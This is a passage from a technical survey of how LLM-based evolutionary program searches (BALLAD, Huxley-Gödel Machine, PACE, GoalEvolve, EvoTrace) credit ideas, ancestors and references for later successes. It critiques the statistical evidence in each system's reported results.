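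A test with nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, gives stronger evidence. The task was to estimate how many edits turn one graph into another. The average result was 4.706 ± 0.026 with lineage credit and 5.178 ± 0.238 without it. With three runs of each version, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in nine. The version without lineage credit also did worse than any of the four original models working alone, so a poor run may account for much of the difference. On a second packing problem, the gap was about the size of its standard error.

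Lineage credit did better on four of the five problems and tied on the fifth, which is mildly encouraging. But even a clear improvement would only show that the rule helps BALLAD choose models, not that the credited programs caused the later successes. It would be useful to compare this with giving the same amount of credit to randomly chosen earlier programs. If that worked equally well, ancestry would not explain the gain.

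### Judging a program by its descendants

BALLAD credits models, but a search can also use descendants to decide which programs to build on. The Huxley-Gödel Machine does this for coding agents that rewrite their own code. Each node is a complete agent, and its children are modified versions of itself. To judge an agent, the system pools the test results of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants:

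$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tests passed in the clade of } a}{\text{all tests taken in the clade of } a}$$

Suppose agent X passed 4 of 10 tests, but its two children passed 8 and 9 of 10. The clade's pass rate is 21 out of 30, or 70%. Agent Y passed 6 of 10, but its only child passed 3 of 10, so its clade's rate is 9 out of 20, or 45%. The system is more likely to build on X, even though Y itself scored higher. The choice is partly random, and more so for clades that have taken few tests.

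Unlike BALLAD, this rule doesn't discount for distance, and it counts failures against an ancestor. It also doesn't need to correct for how often the search has used an agent, because more tests make a pass rate more precise but don't automatically raise it.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the pooled rate predicts how good an agent's descendants will be. It compared the rate with the best average score among the descendants, after removing the results most directly tied to that score. On 60 software-repair tasks, the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.44 and 0.29 for the measures that two earlier systems use. These correlations give more weight to estimates based on more tests. Without the weighting, the gap is much smaller, with correlations of 0.51, 0.44 and 0.41. The best Huxley-Gödel Machine agent solved 56.7% of the tasks, which was two more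 tasks than the best agent from the stronger earlier system.

In this system, a child can't have two parents because the archive is a tree. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., August 2026) added hybrids. It finds a task that two agents from different lineages have attempted and shows a failing agent the record of the other's attempt. The failing agent then adapts any useful behaviour to its own code. The child joins only the failing agent's lineage, so its later test results never count towards the clade that supplied the example.

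This omission could matter a lot. On a set of programming exercises, the best agent from the full system solved 93.2%, compared with 74.6% when Liu and colleagues removed the hybrids. The 18.6-point drop suggests that the examples from other lineages were valuable, though part of it may be chance, because they ran few repeats and the original Huxley-Gödel Machine, which also has no hybrids, reached 77.9%. The source is also hard to confirm afterwards, because the system passes on a record of behaviour rather than files that a program could compare.

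Counting a hybrid in both parents' clades would fix the omission, but it creates the same double-counting problem as BALLAD. Suppose X and Y have a common ancestor, R, and their hybrid passes 8 of 10 tests. If the system added X's and Y's totals to get R's, it would count the hybrid's tests twice. To avoid this, it would have to list R's distinct descendants and then add up their results.

AGAR also tries to value a program as an ancestor. It brings tools from reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from reward, to the evolution of programs. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *AGAR*, define part of the reward for a new program as

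$$\Delta f+\gamma V$$

where $\Delta f$ is its improvement over its parent and $V$ is an estimate of its value as an ancestor, which the system fills in once the program has descendants. They argue that every earlier system they know of effectively sets $\gamma$ to zero and considers only immediate improvement. This is too sweeping, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges agents by their descendants and tree-search agents such as MLEvolve pass rewards back to ancestors.

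AGAR uses a language model to explain which earlier steps led to success, and adds this explanation to the next prompt instead of passing a numerical reward back along the ancestry. Another model call checks the explanation against the recorded ancestry. The explanation can describe a contribution that wouldn't show in a single number, but it is still a model's interpretation.

When a new program draws on two others, AGAR treats one as the parent and the other as inspiration, and measures $\Delta f$ from the parent alone. If the parent scored 60, the inspiration scored 78 and the hybrid scores 80, $\Delta f$ is 20, even though the hybrid scores only 2 points higher than the inspiration, which was already in the prompt.

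Li and colleagues did not measure how much the credit explanations help on their own. They also point out that the estimate $V$ is circular, because it helps decide which programs become parents and is then determined by the results of their descendants. A program can therefore look like a poor ancestor because the search rarely chose it as a parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine and BALLAD share this risk.

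### Sharing the search among lineages

LineageEvo deals with this risk more directly by reserving some of the search for small lineages. It evolves formulas that predict stock returns, beginning with ten formulas that each found a lineage. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lineage-Aware Search Control for LLM-Based Evolutionary Factor Mining*, give the probability of choosing lineage $k$ as

$$\pi(k)=\lambda\,\frac{b_k}{\sum_j b_j}+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{d_k}{\sum_j d_j},\qquad d_k=\frac{1}{m_k+1}$$

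Here $b_k$ is the quality of the lineage's best active formula and $m_k$ is the number of active formulas in the lineage. In the experiments, $\lambda$ was 0.8, so quality determined 80% of the probability and small size determined the other 20%.

This rule kept the search much more varied. With it, the final set of formulas was about as diverse as 8.6 lineages of equal size, compared with 1.5 without it. The average correlation between predictions and actual returns on Chinese stocks was also higher with the rule (0.051) than without it (0.038), although the comparison gives only one figure for each version.

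LineageEvo makes a hybrid by replacing part of one formula with part of another, the donor. It records a primary edge from the formula that supplies the main structure and a secondary edge from the donor. The hybrid joins only the primary parent's lineage.

This can make the search less likely to explore the donor's lineage than before. Suppose lineage A has nine active formulas and a best quality of 3, while lineage B has one formula with a quality of 2. The rule chooses A 51% of the time and B 49%. Combining a formula in A with a part from B then produces a hybrid with a quality of 4, which becomes A's tenth formula. A's probability rises to 56% and B's falls to 44%, even though B supplied the part that made the improvement possible. In BALLAD, the model that wrote the donor formula would have earned the same credit as the model that wrote the primary parent.

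The same imbalance affects what the system learns. Each lineage has notes on which changes have helped or hurt, and the model reads both parents' notes before making a hybrid. Afterwards, LineageEvo can update only the primary lineage's notes and a set shared by all lineages, so the donor's notes never record that its material worked elsewhere.

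## PACE and GoalEvolve: testing one idea at a time

MLEvolve and BALLAD assign credit after the model has already mixed its sources, when it is hard to separate their effects. PACE and GoalEvolve, both from August 2026, set up the steps of a search so that a new program differs from a known parent by one named idea. The evaluator scores both programs, and the difference is evidence about the idea:

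$$\text{gain}=J(A')-J(A)$$

Here $A$ is the parent, $A'$ is the new program and $J$ is the score. This is an ablation in reverse, and it requires no extra evaluation, since the search would have scored the new program anyway.

### PACE stores ideas separately from programs

In most evolutionary searches, a useful function disappears when the program containing it drops out of the population. *PACE* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps such functions permanently in a separate store, where later programs can call them. Each stored function has a short description and fixed code, and if the model changes the code, the result counts as a different function.

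When a program sets a new record for the run, a language model extracts one of the program's internal computations as a piece. At other times, the model invents a piece that differs from the best existing ones. Xie and colleagues point out that an extracted piece may not be what made its program good, so PACE tests it in other programs.

PACE has four ways of making a new program, which it uses equally often:

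| Operator | What the model must do | Piece that gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Add one piece to a parent and keep the parent's other pieces | The added piece |
| Replacement | Swap one of the parent's pieces for another | The new piece |
| Refinement | Keep the same pieces but change their order, settings or interactions | None |
| Crossover | Combine pieces from two parents, with at least one from each | None |

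A parser checks that the new program calls the right pieces. If the model never manages this, PACE ignores the trial.

No piece gets credit during refinement, because refinement adds no new pieces to the program. Any improvement comes from using the existing pieces differently, which isn't evidence for one of them over the others.

Crossover changes several parts of a solution at once, which makes it hard to tell which change improved the score. Suppose one parent uses pieces $a$ and $b$ and scores 70, while the other uses $c$ and scores 60. Their child uses $a$ and $c$ and scores 80. The improvement could come from adding $c$ to the first parent, from dropping $b$, or from the new code that connects $a$ and $c$. The size of the improvement is also unclear, since the child beats one parent by 10 and the other by 20. Insertion also produces a hybrid when the added piece comes from another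 branch, but there is only one new piece to credit.

After an insertion or replacement, PACE records a win if the child scores higher than its parent, and a loss if it ties or does worse. It estimates a piece's success rate as

$$\frac{1+\text{wins}}{2+\text{wins}+\text{losses}}$$

A piece with three wins in four trials has an estimated win rate of 4/6, or 0.67. PACE chooses the next piece by Thompson sampling. It draws a random value for each piece from a distribution around its estimated rate, then picks the piece with the highest value. The distribution is wider for pieces with few trials, so they still get chosen sometimes.

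PACE counts a rise from 80 to 81 the same as a rise from 80 to 95, so it measures how often a piece helps but not how much.

### What a win shows

A win doesn't prove that the new piece helped, because PACE also lets the model reorganise the parent to fit it, and the reorganisation may have improved the score. Refinement could provide a baseline, since it shows how often rewriting alone improves a program. If refinement succeeded in 30% of trials and inserting a certain piece succeeded in 32%, the piece would probably be adding little. Xie and colleagues don't report this comparison. With replacement, the child may also have improved only because it lost a harmful piece.

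The parent also changes from one trial to the next, and PACE pools all the results. Early parents are usually easy to beat. A piece introduced later is tested against stronger parents, so it may have a lower success rate than an older piece even if it is more useful.

Xie and colleagues print their best programs, one of which contains a piece that has no effect. The program plans a tour by repeatedly choosing the next city to visit. One of its three pieces calculates the average distance from the current city to all the unvisited ones, and the program adds 5% of this average to every candidate's score. Since every candidate gets the same bonus, the program would choose the same tour without the piece. The parser can therefore confirm that a program inherited a piece even when that piece contributes nothing to the result.

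Another printed program has two pieces that both calculate one divided by the square of the distance, with slightly different scaling. PACE keeps separate records for them, which splits the evidence about what is essentially one idea.

### How well PACE works

Xie and colleagues tested PACE on driving a simulated car, controlling a two-legged robot, and two versions of the problem of finding a short tour through a set of cities. They ran each method three times, with 1,000 evaluations per run, using GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. The table compares PACE with the best of the other methods that use language models to write programs.

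| Task | PACE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car (higher is better) | 98.90 | 84.17 |
| Walking robot (higher is better) | 133.71 | 15.42 |
| Tour of 1,000 cities, built one city at a time (lower is better) | 26.596 | 26.862 |
| Tour of 1,000 cities, found by an ant-colony solver (lower is better) | 28.130 | 28.305 |

These test results are for the single program from each method that did best in training. The average training scores on the racing task were much closer, at 92.4 for PACE and 91.9 for its nearest rival. A neural network trained in the usual way scored 322.38 on the walking robot task, far above any of the written programs. PACE also used about twice as many tokens as EoH, a standard evolutionary method.

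The ablations give a better idea of what the credit rule contributes. They show average training scores with standard deviations:

| Version | Racing car (higher is better) | Ant-colony tour (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.4 ± 7.7 | 5.805 ± 0.014 |
| Random choice of piece | 85.1 ± 9.2 | 5.815 ± 0.025 |
| Without insertion | 91.0 ± 1.7 | 5.818 ± 0.012 |
| Without replacement | 91.2 ± 2.3 | 5.824 ± 0.006 |
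| Without refinement | 79.4 ± 9.6 | 5.832 ± 0.025 |
| Without crossover | 91.3 ± 5.7 | 5.824 ± 0.009 |

The second row comes closest to isolating the effect of credit, because that version keeps the pieces but ignores their records. The paper calls that version's results a severe drop on both tasks, but the numbers don't support this. The gap on the racing task is 7.3 points, with a standard error of about 6.9. The gap on the tour task is 0.010, and the paper attributes a difference of 0.009 elsewhere in the same ablations to natural noise.

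Removing refinement hurt performance most on both tasks, even though refinement doesn't assign credit to any piece. How the pieces fit together may matter more than which piece PACE picks next, but three runs per version are too few to be confident of this either.

### GoalEvolve starts four branches from one parent

GoalEvolve rewrites part of OpenROAD, an open-source program for designing computer chips. This part runs after OpenROAD has placed the components, and adjusts them to make the chip faster or save power. OpenROAD then routes the wires between the components, which can undo these gains, so a change that looks good before routing may be worthless in the finished design.

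Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GoalEvolve*, set targets for three measures of the design after routing. These are timing violations (the total amount by which signals arrive late), leakage power, which the chip loses even when idle, and dynamic power, which it uses when it switches. The remaining gap for measure $i$ is

$$r_i=\max\left(0,\frac{q_i-u_i}{s_i}\right)$$

where $q_i$ is the current value, $u_i$ is the target and $s_i$ is the size of the gap at the start. If the original program misses a target, its gap is 1, and the gap falls to 0 once the system meets the target.

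A language model called the Teacher finds the largest weighted gap, works out which stage is responsible and plans four changes. Four coding agents, called Students, then each make one change to a separate copy of the same parent. Two of them, the Explorers, try new ideas. The Enhancer strengthens a mechanism with promising but unstable results, and the Integrator combines mechanisms that have already passed tests. Each plan states the expected effect and a result that would count against the idea.

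The Students may fix their own coding errors, but they must keep to the assigned idea. Arbor, a similar research agent, has the same rule. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) explains that if an agent could switch to another hypothesis when its score stalled, the score would no longer be evidence about the original one.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) goes further and recommends running only one experiment at a time, because parallel runs make the effect of each change harder to identify. This seems unnecessary when every branch has its own copy of the program and is compared with the same parent. The drawback of GoalEvolve's approach is that the four Students can't learn from one another's results until the next round.

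### Separating a gain from the damage it causes

GoalEvolve compares each branch with the parent twice, first right after the stage that the Student changed and again at the end of the whole process. The first comparison measures the local effect, which is the improvement in the target measure, and the "optimization debt", which is any worsening in the other measures. The second shows how much of the improvement remains and how much of the worsening later stages reversed.

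Suppose a parent uses 50 units of power and has 100 units of timing violations. A change cuts power to 40 but raises violations to 130, so it has a local effect of 10 and a debt of 30. By the end, the new version uses 42 units of power and has 105 units of violations, while the parent's figures are still 50 and 100. The change has kept 8 of its 10 units of power savings, and later stages have removed 25 of the 30 units of debt. A search based only on the first comparison might have rejected the change.

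The system stores the code change and the results, and labels the idea as validated, promising, pending or invalid. It keeps failures too, so the Teacher doesn't propose them again.

This separation reveals a trade-off but doesn't determine whether it is worthwhile. On a chip design called AES, the final version cut leakage power by 70% and dynamic power by 22%, meeting both power targets, but timing violations rose from 12.44 to 15.57 nanoseconds. The original program was only 0.44 nanoseconds short of the timing target, so the timing gap grew to 8.1 times its original size. If all three gaps were measured this way and counted equally, their average would rise from 1 to 2.7, making the new version worse than the original.

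### Whether the attribution step helps

Across eight chip designs, GoalEvolve reduced timing violations by an average of 31%, leakage power by 21% and dynamic power by 9% compared with standard OpenROAD. Liu and colleagues also ran the standard optimisation repeatedly on five designs, for nearly as long as GoalEvolve's version took. GoalEvolve's version had 41% less leakage power and 15% less dynamic power on average, so extra running time doesn't explain the power savings. It had more timing violations than the repeated standard runs on three of the five designs.

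The GoalEvolve paper also compares its system with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on three designs. Both systems used the same language model, targets and number of evaluations. GoalEvolve did better on seven of the nine measures and had 26% fewer timing violations on average. Most of that average comes from one design, where GoalEvolve had 73% fewer violations than Codex. On another, it had 7% more. Codex worked without GoalEvolve's diagnosis, memory or planning, so this test can't show how much of the improvement came from the common parent or from tracking debt.

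The evidence for Pro² Agent, a later system for machine-learning research, has the same gap. The system branches from the best program so far, and a reviewer agent rejects changes that alter more than one variable, "to preserve scientific attribution". *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports medals on 70.7% of the MLE-Bench tasks within 24 hours, but none of its ablations removes the one-variable rule.

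The rule is also hard to follow. The reviewer allows extra changes when necessary, such as a new learning rate for a different network. In a breast cancer detection task, one hypothesis combined higher-resolution images with focal loss. The score rose from 0.258 to 0.351, but the test couldn't show which change was responsible.

*Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (Lin, Nian and Fang, 2026) tested attribution more directly. Its system evolves programs that rank search results. After each evaluation, the system records which functions and constants differ from the parent program and how each measure changed, then shows recent records to the model. The model can make several changes at once, so the system can't separate the effects of functions that changed together.

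They removed only this list and kept the separate measures. The average score on new queries from three datasets was 0.403 with the list and 0.382 without it. This is weak evidence that the list helps, because the difference of 0.021 has a standard error of about 0.022 and the version without the list did better on one dataset. On a circle-packing problem, the system did no better than the one it was built on. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the problem having a single score, which leaves the list with little to add. Their explanation fits GoalEvolve's focus on problems where improving one measure can harm another.

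### The same idea in a different host

Starting from a common parent removes differences in starting point, but the result still measures the effect of one idea in one program. In the packing example, holding back the smallest boxes raised A's score from 80 to 90. The same rule might add nothing to a program that already filled gaps well, and it might lower the score of one that used small boxes early to make level surfaces.

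Liu and colleagues showed how much context matters, although they changed the chip and not the program around the idea. They took the version of OpenROAD that GoalEvolve had evolved for AES and ran it unchanged on the other seven designs. It had increased timing violations by 25% on AES, but it reduced them on all seven other designs, by 47% on average. The versions evolved separately for those seven designs reduced violations by only 39% on average, but six of them came closer than the AES version to the combined timing and power targets.

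A component's effect can also depend on the other components in the program. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components in a question-answering agent. Tool use was the most valuable component. Over ten repeats, an agent with only tool use scored 0.233, while an agent with all five components scored 0.177. A component that helps a bare agent may therefore be useless or harmful in a fuller one.

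The highest-scoring program may not be the best parent for testing new ideas. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same improvement process to the members of four pools of evolved agents. In every pool, an agent other than the highest scorer improved the most on average. GoalEvolve normally uses its best version as the common parent and considers others only when progress stalls, so it could reject an idea that would have worked in another parent. PACE tries its pieces in more varied parents, but this makes their success rates harder to compare.

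### Ideas that work together

Testing ideas separately can also miss gains that depend on a combination. Suppose a parent scores 60. Adding $a$ raises it to 62, adding $b$ raises it to 61, and adding both raises it to 70. The separate gains add up to 3 points, which leaves 7 of the 10 unassigned. If the search adds $a$ first and then $b$, each idea's gain over its immediate parent is 2 for $a$ and 8 for $b$. In the opposite order, it is 1 for $b$ and 9 for $a$. Several rules exist for dividing such a gain, but they need the scores of the different combinations.

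Xie and colleagues acknowledge that PACE may miss these interactions. GoalEvolve's Integrator can find that a combination works, but its result applies to the combination as a whole.

ScholarEvolve, which improves the software around a language model, offers a partial solution. In *Learning from Research*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) divide this software into five modules and first test changes to one module at a time against a fixed base. They add up the separate gains to predict which combinations will do well, then test the most promising ones. The difference between the actual and predicted gains measures the interaction between the changes, which would be the missing 7 points in the example above. However, this method is unlikely to select changes that help only when combined.

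The number of combinations quickly grows too large to test them all. With three alternatives for each of five modules, there are 15 single changes to test but 1,024 combinations, including the original.

Even single changes need many trials when results vary. About half of PACE's 1,000 evaluations are insertions or replacements. If a run built up 50 pieces, each would get around ten trials on average, but reliably telling a 30% success rate from a 20% one takes about 290 trials of each piece. GoalEvolve had only 12 evaluations on two of the designs in its comparison with Codex, so it could test few ideas more than once. Another option is to rerun only the steps that led to the best result, after the search has finished.

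## EvoTrace and EvoReplay: rerunning the steps that led to a success

Researchers can rerun a step of a finished search only if they have the model's full input at that step, and search systems differ in how much of that input they log. In May 2026, Pelleriti and colleagues released EvoTrace, a public dataset of complete search records, and EvoReplay, a software package for replaying the saved steps. EvoReplay works on finished runs, whereas PACE and GoalEvolve build their tests into the search.

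EvoTrace covers 121 runs of 100 steps each, using four search frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) and five language models. Six of the 16 tasks are mathematical problems, such as packing circles, and the other ten are programming-contest problems. The runs produced 10,672 different programs. For each program, the dataset stores its full code, parents, score, evaluator output and exact prompt, including any other programs in the prompt. Pelleriti and colleagues left out any run they could not rerun with its original evaluator.

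### Rerunning 36 breakthroughs

Pelleriti and colleagues chose 36 breakthroughs, which they describe as programs that set a new best score for their run. They sent each saved prompt to a language model ten more times. In the median case, every rerun produced a working program that the evaluator accepted, none reproduced the original program exactly, and the typical score was 0.76 times the original score.

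An exact match is a strict test because a renamed variable or a different comment is enough to fail it, so some reruns may have used the same idea in slightly different code. Still, the result shows that the same prompt could have produced many other programs. This weakens the case for treating one node as the source of a success, because another node might have played the same part in the ancestry if the model had written a different program from that prompt.

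Luck probably explains some of the drop in score. A program counts as a breakthrough only if it beats everything before it, so the sample favours lucky results. Reruns would tend to score lower even if nothing else had changed.

Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that "the score gain is broadly reproducible" from the same prompt. The figure of 0.76 doesn't show this, because it compares the rerun with the original program and not with the parent. Suppose the parent scored 90 and the breakthrough scored 100. A rerun that scores 76 has reached 0.76 of the original score, but it is 14 points worse than the parent. A better measure is the share of the gain that a rerun recovers:

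$$\frac{J(\text{rerun})-J(\text{parent})}{J(\text{original})-J(\text{parent})}$$

$J$ is again the score. A rerun that scores 96 recovers 0.6 of the gain, while one that scores 90 recovers none. In one published example, reruns of a step on an autocorrelation problem reached 0.96 of the original score but seem to have recovered none of the gain. Pelleriti and colleagues label the pattern "parent-revert", which suggests that the reruns fell back to the parent's level.

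The paper names four of the 36 programs, and two of those names end in "neutral" and "regress", which is odd for programs that set records. Reruns of the "regress" program scored 1.11 times the original. The replays used both the original models and substitutes, and the published medians combine the two.

These reruns can't show which item in the prompt mattered, because the parent, the references, the past scores and the instructions were all there every time. Rerunning an unchanged prompt measures how much the outcome depends on chance, so testing the effect of a source requires changing the prompt.

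A search can reuse a good prompt without knowing which part of it matters. *Tree Sampling for Reinforcement Learning in Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that stores the prompts that led to new best results and reuses them when progress stalls. On one task, the system's 30 best programs kept improving for longer with this store than without it.

### When success becomes likely

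Rerunning one step starts from the point the search had already reached, so it doesn't show which earlier event made the success likely. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, distinguish the event that directly produces a success from the earlier "potentiating" events that made it more likely. To find the potentiating events, they restart the search from many points in its history and run it to the end each time.

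Ferguson and Lalejini's demonstration used a simple evolutionary search with random changes and no language model. The programs had to classify a number as small, large or neither. Only three of 1,000 runs found a perfect solution. For each of those three runs, the researchers saved the whole population at every generation, restarted the search 100 times from each saved population, and counted how many restarts succeeded.

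In the first run, the best score jumped from 48% to 75% at generation 28, but this barely changed the chance of eventual success. That chance rose from 1% to 40% at generation 39, while the best score stayed at 75% and the main lineage did not change. Neither the scores nor the lineage would have revealed the decisive step. In the second run, the biggest rise in the chance of success, from 5% to 62%, did come with a small rise in the best score.

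A decisive step can even lower the score. Ferguson and Lalejini cite an earlier experiment in which one harmful mutation raised the chance of success by 64 percentage points, and that success came 26 steps later in the lineage.

Searches that use language models provide weaker evidence of the same pattern. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that looks for better ways to train language models. On 33 occasions the agent kept a parent that scored below the standard method, and 27 of these parents eventually had descendants that beat that method. The paper calls this evidence retrospective because nobody tested what would have happened with different parents. In Li's equation searches, the important moment seems to have come much earlier. Ranking runs by the quality of their first proposals alone, which had no parents, placed a successful run above an unsuccessful one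 about 96% of the time.

Restarting from every point takes a lot of computation. Ferguson and Lalejini needed about 36,700 restarts for their three runs. A typical EvoTrace run makes 134 calls to a language model, so restarting it 100 times from each of its 100 steps would take roughly 670,000 calls. Ferguson and Lalejini suggest starting with a few widely spaced points and adding more wherever the chance of success changes sharply. This needs far fewer restarts, but it can miss a brief rise and fall in the chance of success between two points.

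### Short ancestries and returning code

In EvoTrace runs, the median chain of parents from the best program back to the starting program is six steps long on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems. In a run of about 100 programs, more than 90 are therefore usually outside that chain.

Pelleriti and colleagues write that most of the search budget goes to "dead branches that do not contribute to the final best". The parent chain alone doesn't establish this, because a program outside it can still appear in a prompt as a reference. Researchers could count such programs using EvoTrace's saved prompts.

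Deleted lines often return, which makes it harder to tell from the code which step came first. In the median run, about 30% of the lines added had already been deleted earlier in the same lineage. Half of the returns happened within about five steps of the deletion. In one run, a program for placing points in a triangle contained the line `cooling_rate = 0.99992`, which controls how quickly the search reduces its exploration. The next version changed the value to 0.99988. Four steps later the old line came back, then disappeared and returned again.

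The main text describes the 30% as exact copies, but the definition in an appendix also includes lines that match except for their numbers, and changes to comments or spacing. The share of exact copies may therefore be lower than 30%.

The rate of returning lines also rose during 118 of the 121 runs. Pelleriti and colleagues see this as a sign of wasted effort, but some increase would happen anyway, because deleted lines accumulate during a run and a new line has more chances to match one of them by accident.

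Even a lower rate would be a problem for the tools that programmers use to find the latest edit to a line, because they would identify the step that restored the line rather than the step that first added it. Researchers would also have to search the deleted code.

It also matters whether the model copied the line from an older program in the prompt or simply tends to write that line. Researchers could test this by removing every program containing the line from the prompt and seeing how often it still returned. How often old code returns also depends heavily on how the model makes edits. On one contest problem, 20% of changed lines brought back old code with different numbers when DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote diffs, compared with 2% when it rewrote the whole program.

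### New structure or better constants

A program's score depends on its structure and on the constants in it, such as step sizes and time limits. A new program often changes both, so a rise in score may have little to do with the new idea. Pelleriti and colleagues tested this by changing only the constants in programs from the middle of a run.

They first asked a language model to pick up to eight constants in a program and give a sensible range for each. An automatic tuner then tried 24 combinations. The first eight were random, and a statistical model chose the other 16 based on the results so far. The comparison with the full run is

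$$\text{tuning gap}=\text{best score in the run}-\text{best score after tuning}$$

If a mid-run program scores 70, its tuned version scores 79 and the run ends at 80, the tuning gap is 1, the only point of the 10-point gain that tuning could not produce.

Tuning improved 22 of 36 mid-run programs. It matched or beat the run's final best in 13 of the 15 cases that Pelleriti and colleagues compared. In the largest gain, a run on the triangle problem had reached 0.521 after 100 steps, while tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886. The researchers don't explain why they compared only 15 of the 36 programs with the final best, so the 13-of-15 rate may not be typical. The finding also applies only to the mathematical tasks.

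The result shows that later structural changes were often unnecessary for reaching the final score, since tuning could also reach it. Those changes may still have had an effect in the original run, but the result is a reason to be cautious about calling a late step decisive.

The same problem affects hybrids. Suppose a parent scores 70 and a hybrid that borrows an idea from another branch scores 80. If tuning only the parent's constants raises its score to 79, most of the hybrid's gain could have come from new constants rather than the borrowed idea. A fair comparison would tune both programs for the same number of trials, because the hybrid may also have room to improve.

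A step can also look decisive because the score is misleading. The contest problems have private tests that the search does not use. Pelleriti and colleagues compared the starting and final programs on these tests for 30 combinations of run and problem. The final program did better in nine, worse in nine and the same in 12. On one problem, OpenEvolve's final program gained 1,606 rating points, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 despite a better public score. A record of which step raised the public score would be accurate for both runs, but ShinkaEvolve's improvement did not carry over to the private tests.

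### Asking a model to label the edits

EvoReplay also uses a language model to sort each edit into one or more of nine types, such as a bug fix, a change of algorithm or the tuning of constants. To check the labels, the study's first author classified 200 edits from three runs without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels agreed well, with a kappa of 0.77, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They were identical for 74.5% of the edits. However, the first author had also proposed the original categories, so an outsider might agree with the model less often.

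Pelleriti and colleagues say that labeling failed for one category, "external dependency", which covers adding or removing a software library, but they give no separate score for it. The strongest link between an edit type and success depends on this label, which is the least reliable. The odds of an improvement were 3.58 times as high for edits with this label as for edits without it, compared with 1.61 for efficiency changes and 1.55 for changes of algorithm. A simple program could check this category much more reliably by looking for import statements.

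Better labels would not be enough to identify the cause of an improvement, because about two thirds of edits have more than one label. The paper's clearest example of a new library is an edit that adds JAX, a tool for fast numerical computing, but the same edit also replaces almost the entire program with a new optimisation method. The score rose by 0.991, and we can't tell from the labels how much of that rise came from the library and how much from the method.

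### Leaving out one reference

The most direct way to test a reference's effect on a hybrid program would be to remove the reference from the prompt that produced the hybrid, replay the step many times, and compare the scores with those from the full prompt. EvoTrace stores the data needed for this test, but no published study appears to have run it on a hybrid program.

The EvoReplay documentation, by Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, lists replay options called "no_history" and "no_other_context". As their names suggest, these drop whole categories of material rather than one chosen program. The paper reports no results for either option.

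For the packing hybrid H, whose prompt contained A as the primary parent and B, C and D as references, a test of C would need three versions of the prompt:

| Version | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The original prompt | Shows how much results vary by chance |
| The prompt without C | Shows the effect of losing C |
| The prompt with C replaced by another program of similar length and score | Shows whether C's content mattered, or whether any extra program would have helped |

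The first version is essential. In the packing example, ten reruns without C never produced the small-box rule, but this is only weak evidence for C if reruns with C rarely produce it either. H's score of 90 is a poor baseline because H was the best result of its run. Ten failures are also too few to rule out a modest chance of success without C. If each rerun had a 26% chance of producing the rule, all ten would fail to produce it about one time in 20.

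The third version replaces C with another program, because deleting C makes the prompt shorter and changes the mix of programs, which could affect the model for reasons unrelated to C's idea. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) similarly objects that removing whole steps from an agent's run puts the system in a situation unlike those it normally meets. The paper's preferred method is to have the agent redo the step under normal conditions. For a reference, a replacement program is a reasonable compromise.

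The results should be compared as distributions, because an average can hide failures. On one circle-packing step, half of Pelleriti and colleagues' reruns failed in the evaluator. One simple measure of C's effect uses a target score $t$:

$$P(J>t\mid \text{full prompt})-P(J>t\mid \text{prompt without }C)$$

If 40% of programs beat the target with C and 20% without it, C raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points. Detecting a difference of this size reliably would take about 80 reruns of each version. Researchers should also check whether each program's code contains the small-box rule, to see whether C helped by supplying it or in some other way.

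*Bridge Evidence* (2026) uses almost this design on agents that search for documents. It deletes one document from a list of ten search results, keeps everything before that step the same, and lets the agent continue. The paper attributes any later change to the missing document "and to nothing else". That claim is too strong if the agent's choices are partly random, because two runs with identical documents could also differ. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles this by running each version many times and reporting a range of outcomes. It also reruns steps with nothing changed to measure the effect of chance.

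Chong and colleagues removed a single source in their experiments with negotiation prompts. When they asked a model to rewrite a prompt without moving it towards the donor, including the donor's replies made no consistent difference. The new version was closer to the donor with the replies than without them in eight of 16 pairs, the number expected by chance. But they made only one version per pair in each condition, and they didn't tell the model to borrow anything, whereas a prompt for a hybrid program normally does.

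Other studies remove much more at once. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) includes a test that hides the leaderboard, the shared notes and the list of recent activity together. The agent can still read the code of the best program so far, so this test doesn't remove all inherited material either. *Researcher-in-the-Loop Evolutionary Discovery of Entanglement-Assisted Quantum Code Families* (2026) compares fresh attempts with attempts given the best and latest programs. Over ten paired runs, providing those programs showed a clear benefit under only one of four sets of instructions.

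In the largest test of inheritance, which concerns the primary parent, Yang and Shi (2026) ran 1,750 searches for better prompts and short programs. Their paper, *Lineage Is Memory*, compares searches in which the model edited the best version so far with searches in which it always edited the starting version. Building on the best version raised average accuracy by 0.238 across seven tasks. Most of the benefit came on tasks with hidden rules that the model could learn only from its mistakes. Inheritance made almost no difference on two tasks that the model could already do well.

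This may help explain why parents made no measurable difference in Li's equation searches. A parent is most useful when it contains something the model can't easily produce again, and the same may be true of a reference. Yang and Shi didn't test this for references, which they switched off in every run. Once a parent had solved some cases, the model also saw different mistakes in the next round, so part of the benefit may have come from this new feedback rather than the parent's text.

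Li's results on programs give a reason to test references separately, since borrowing may help on tasks where a long ancestry does not. On a harder set of bin-packing problems, Li found some benefit from combining programs and from keeping useful material outside the prompts, but not from running more generations.

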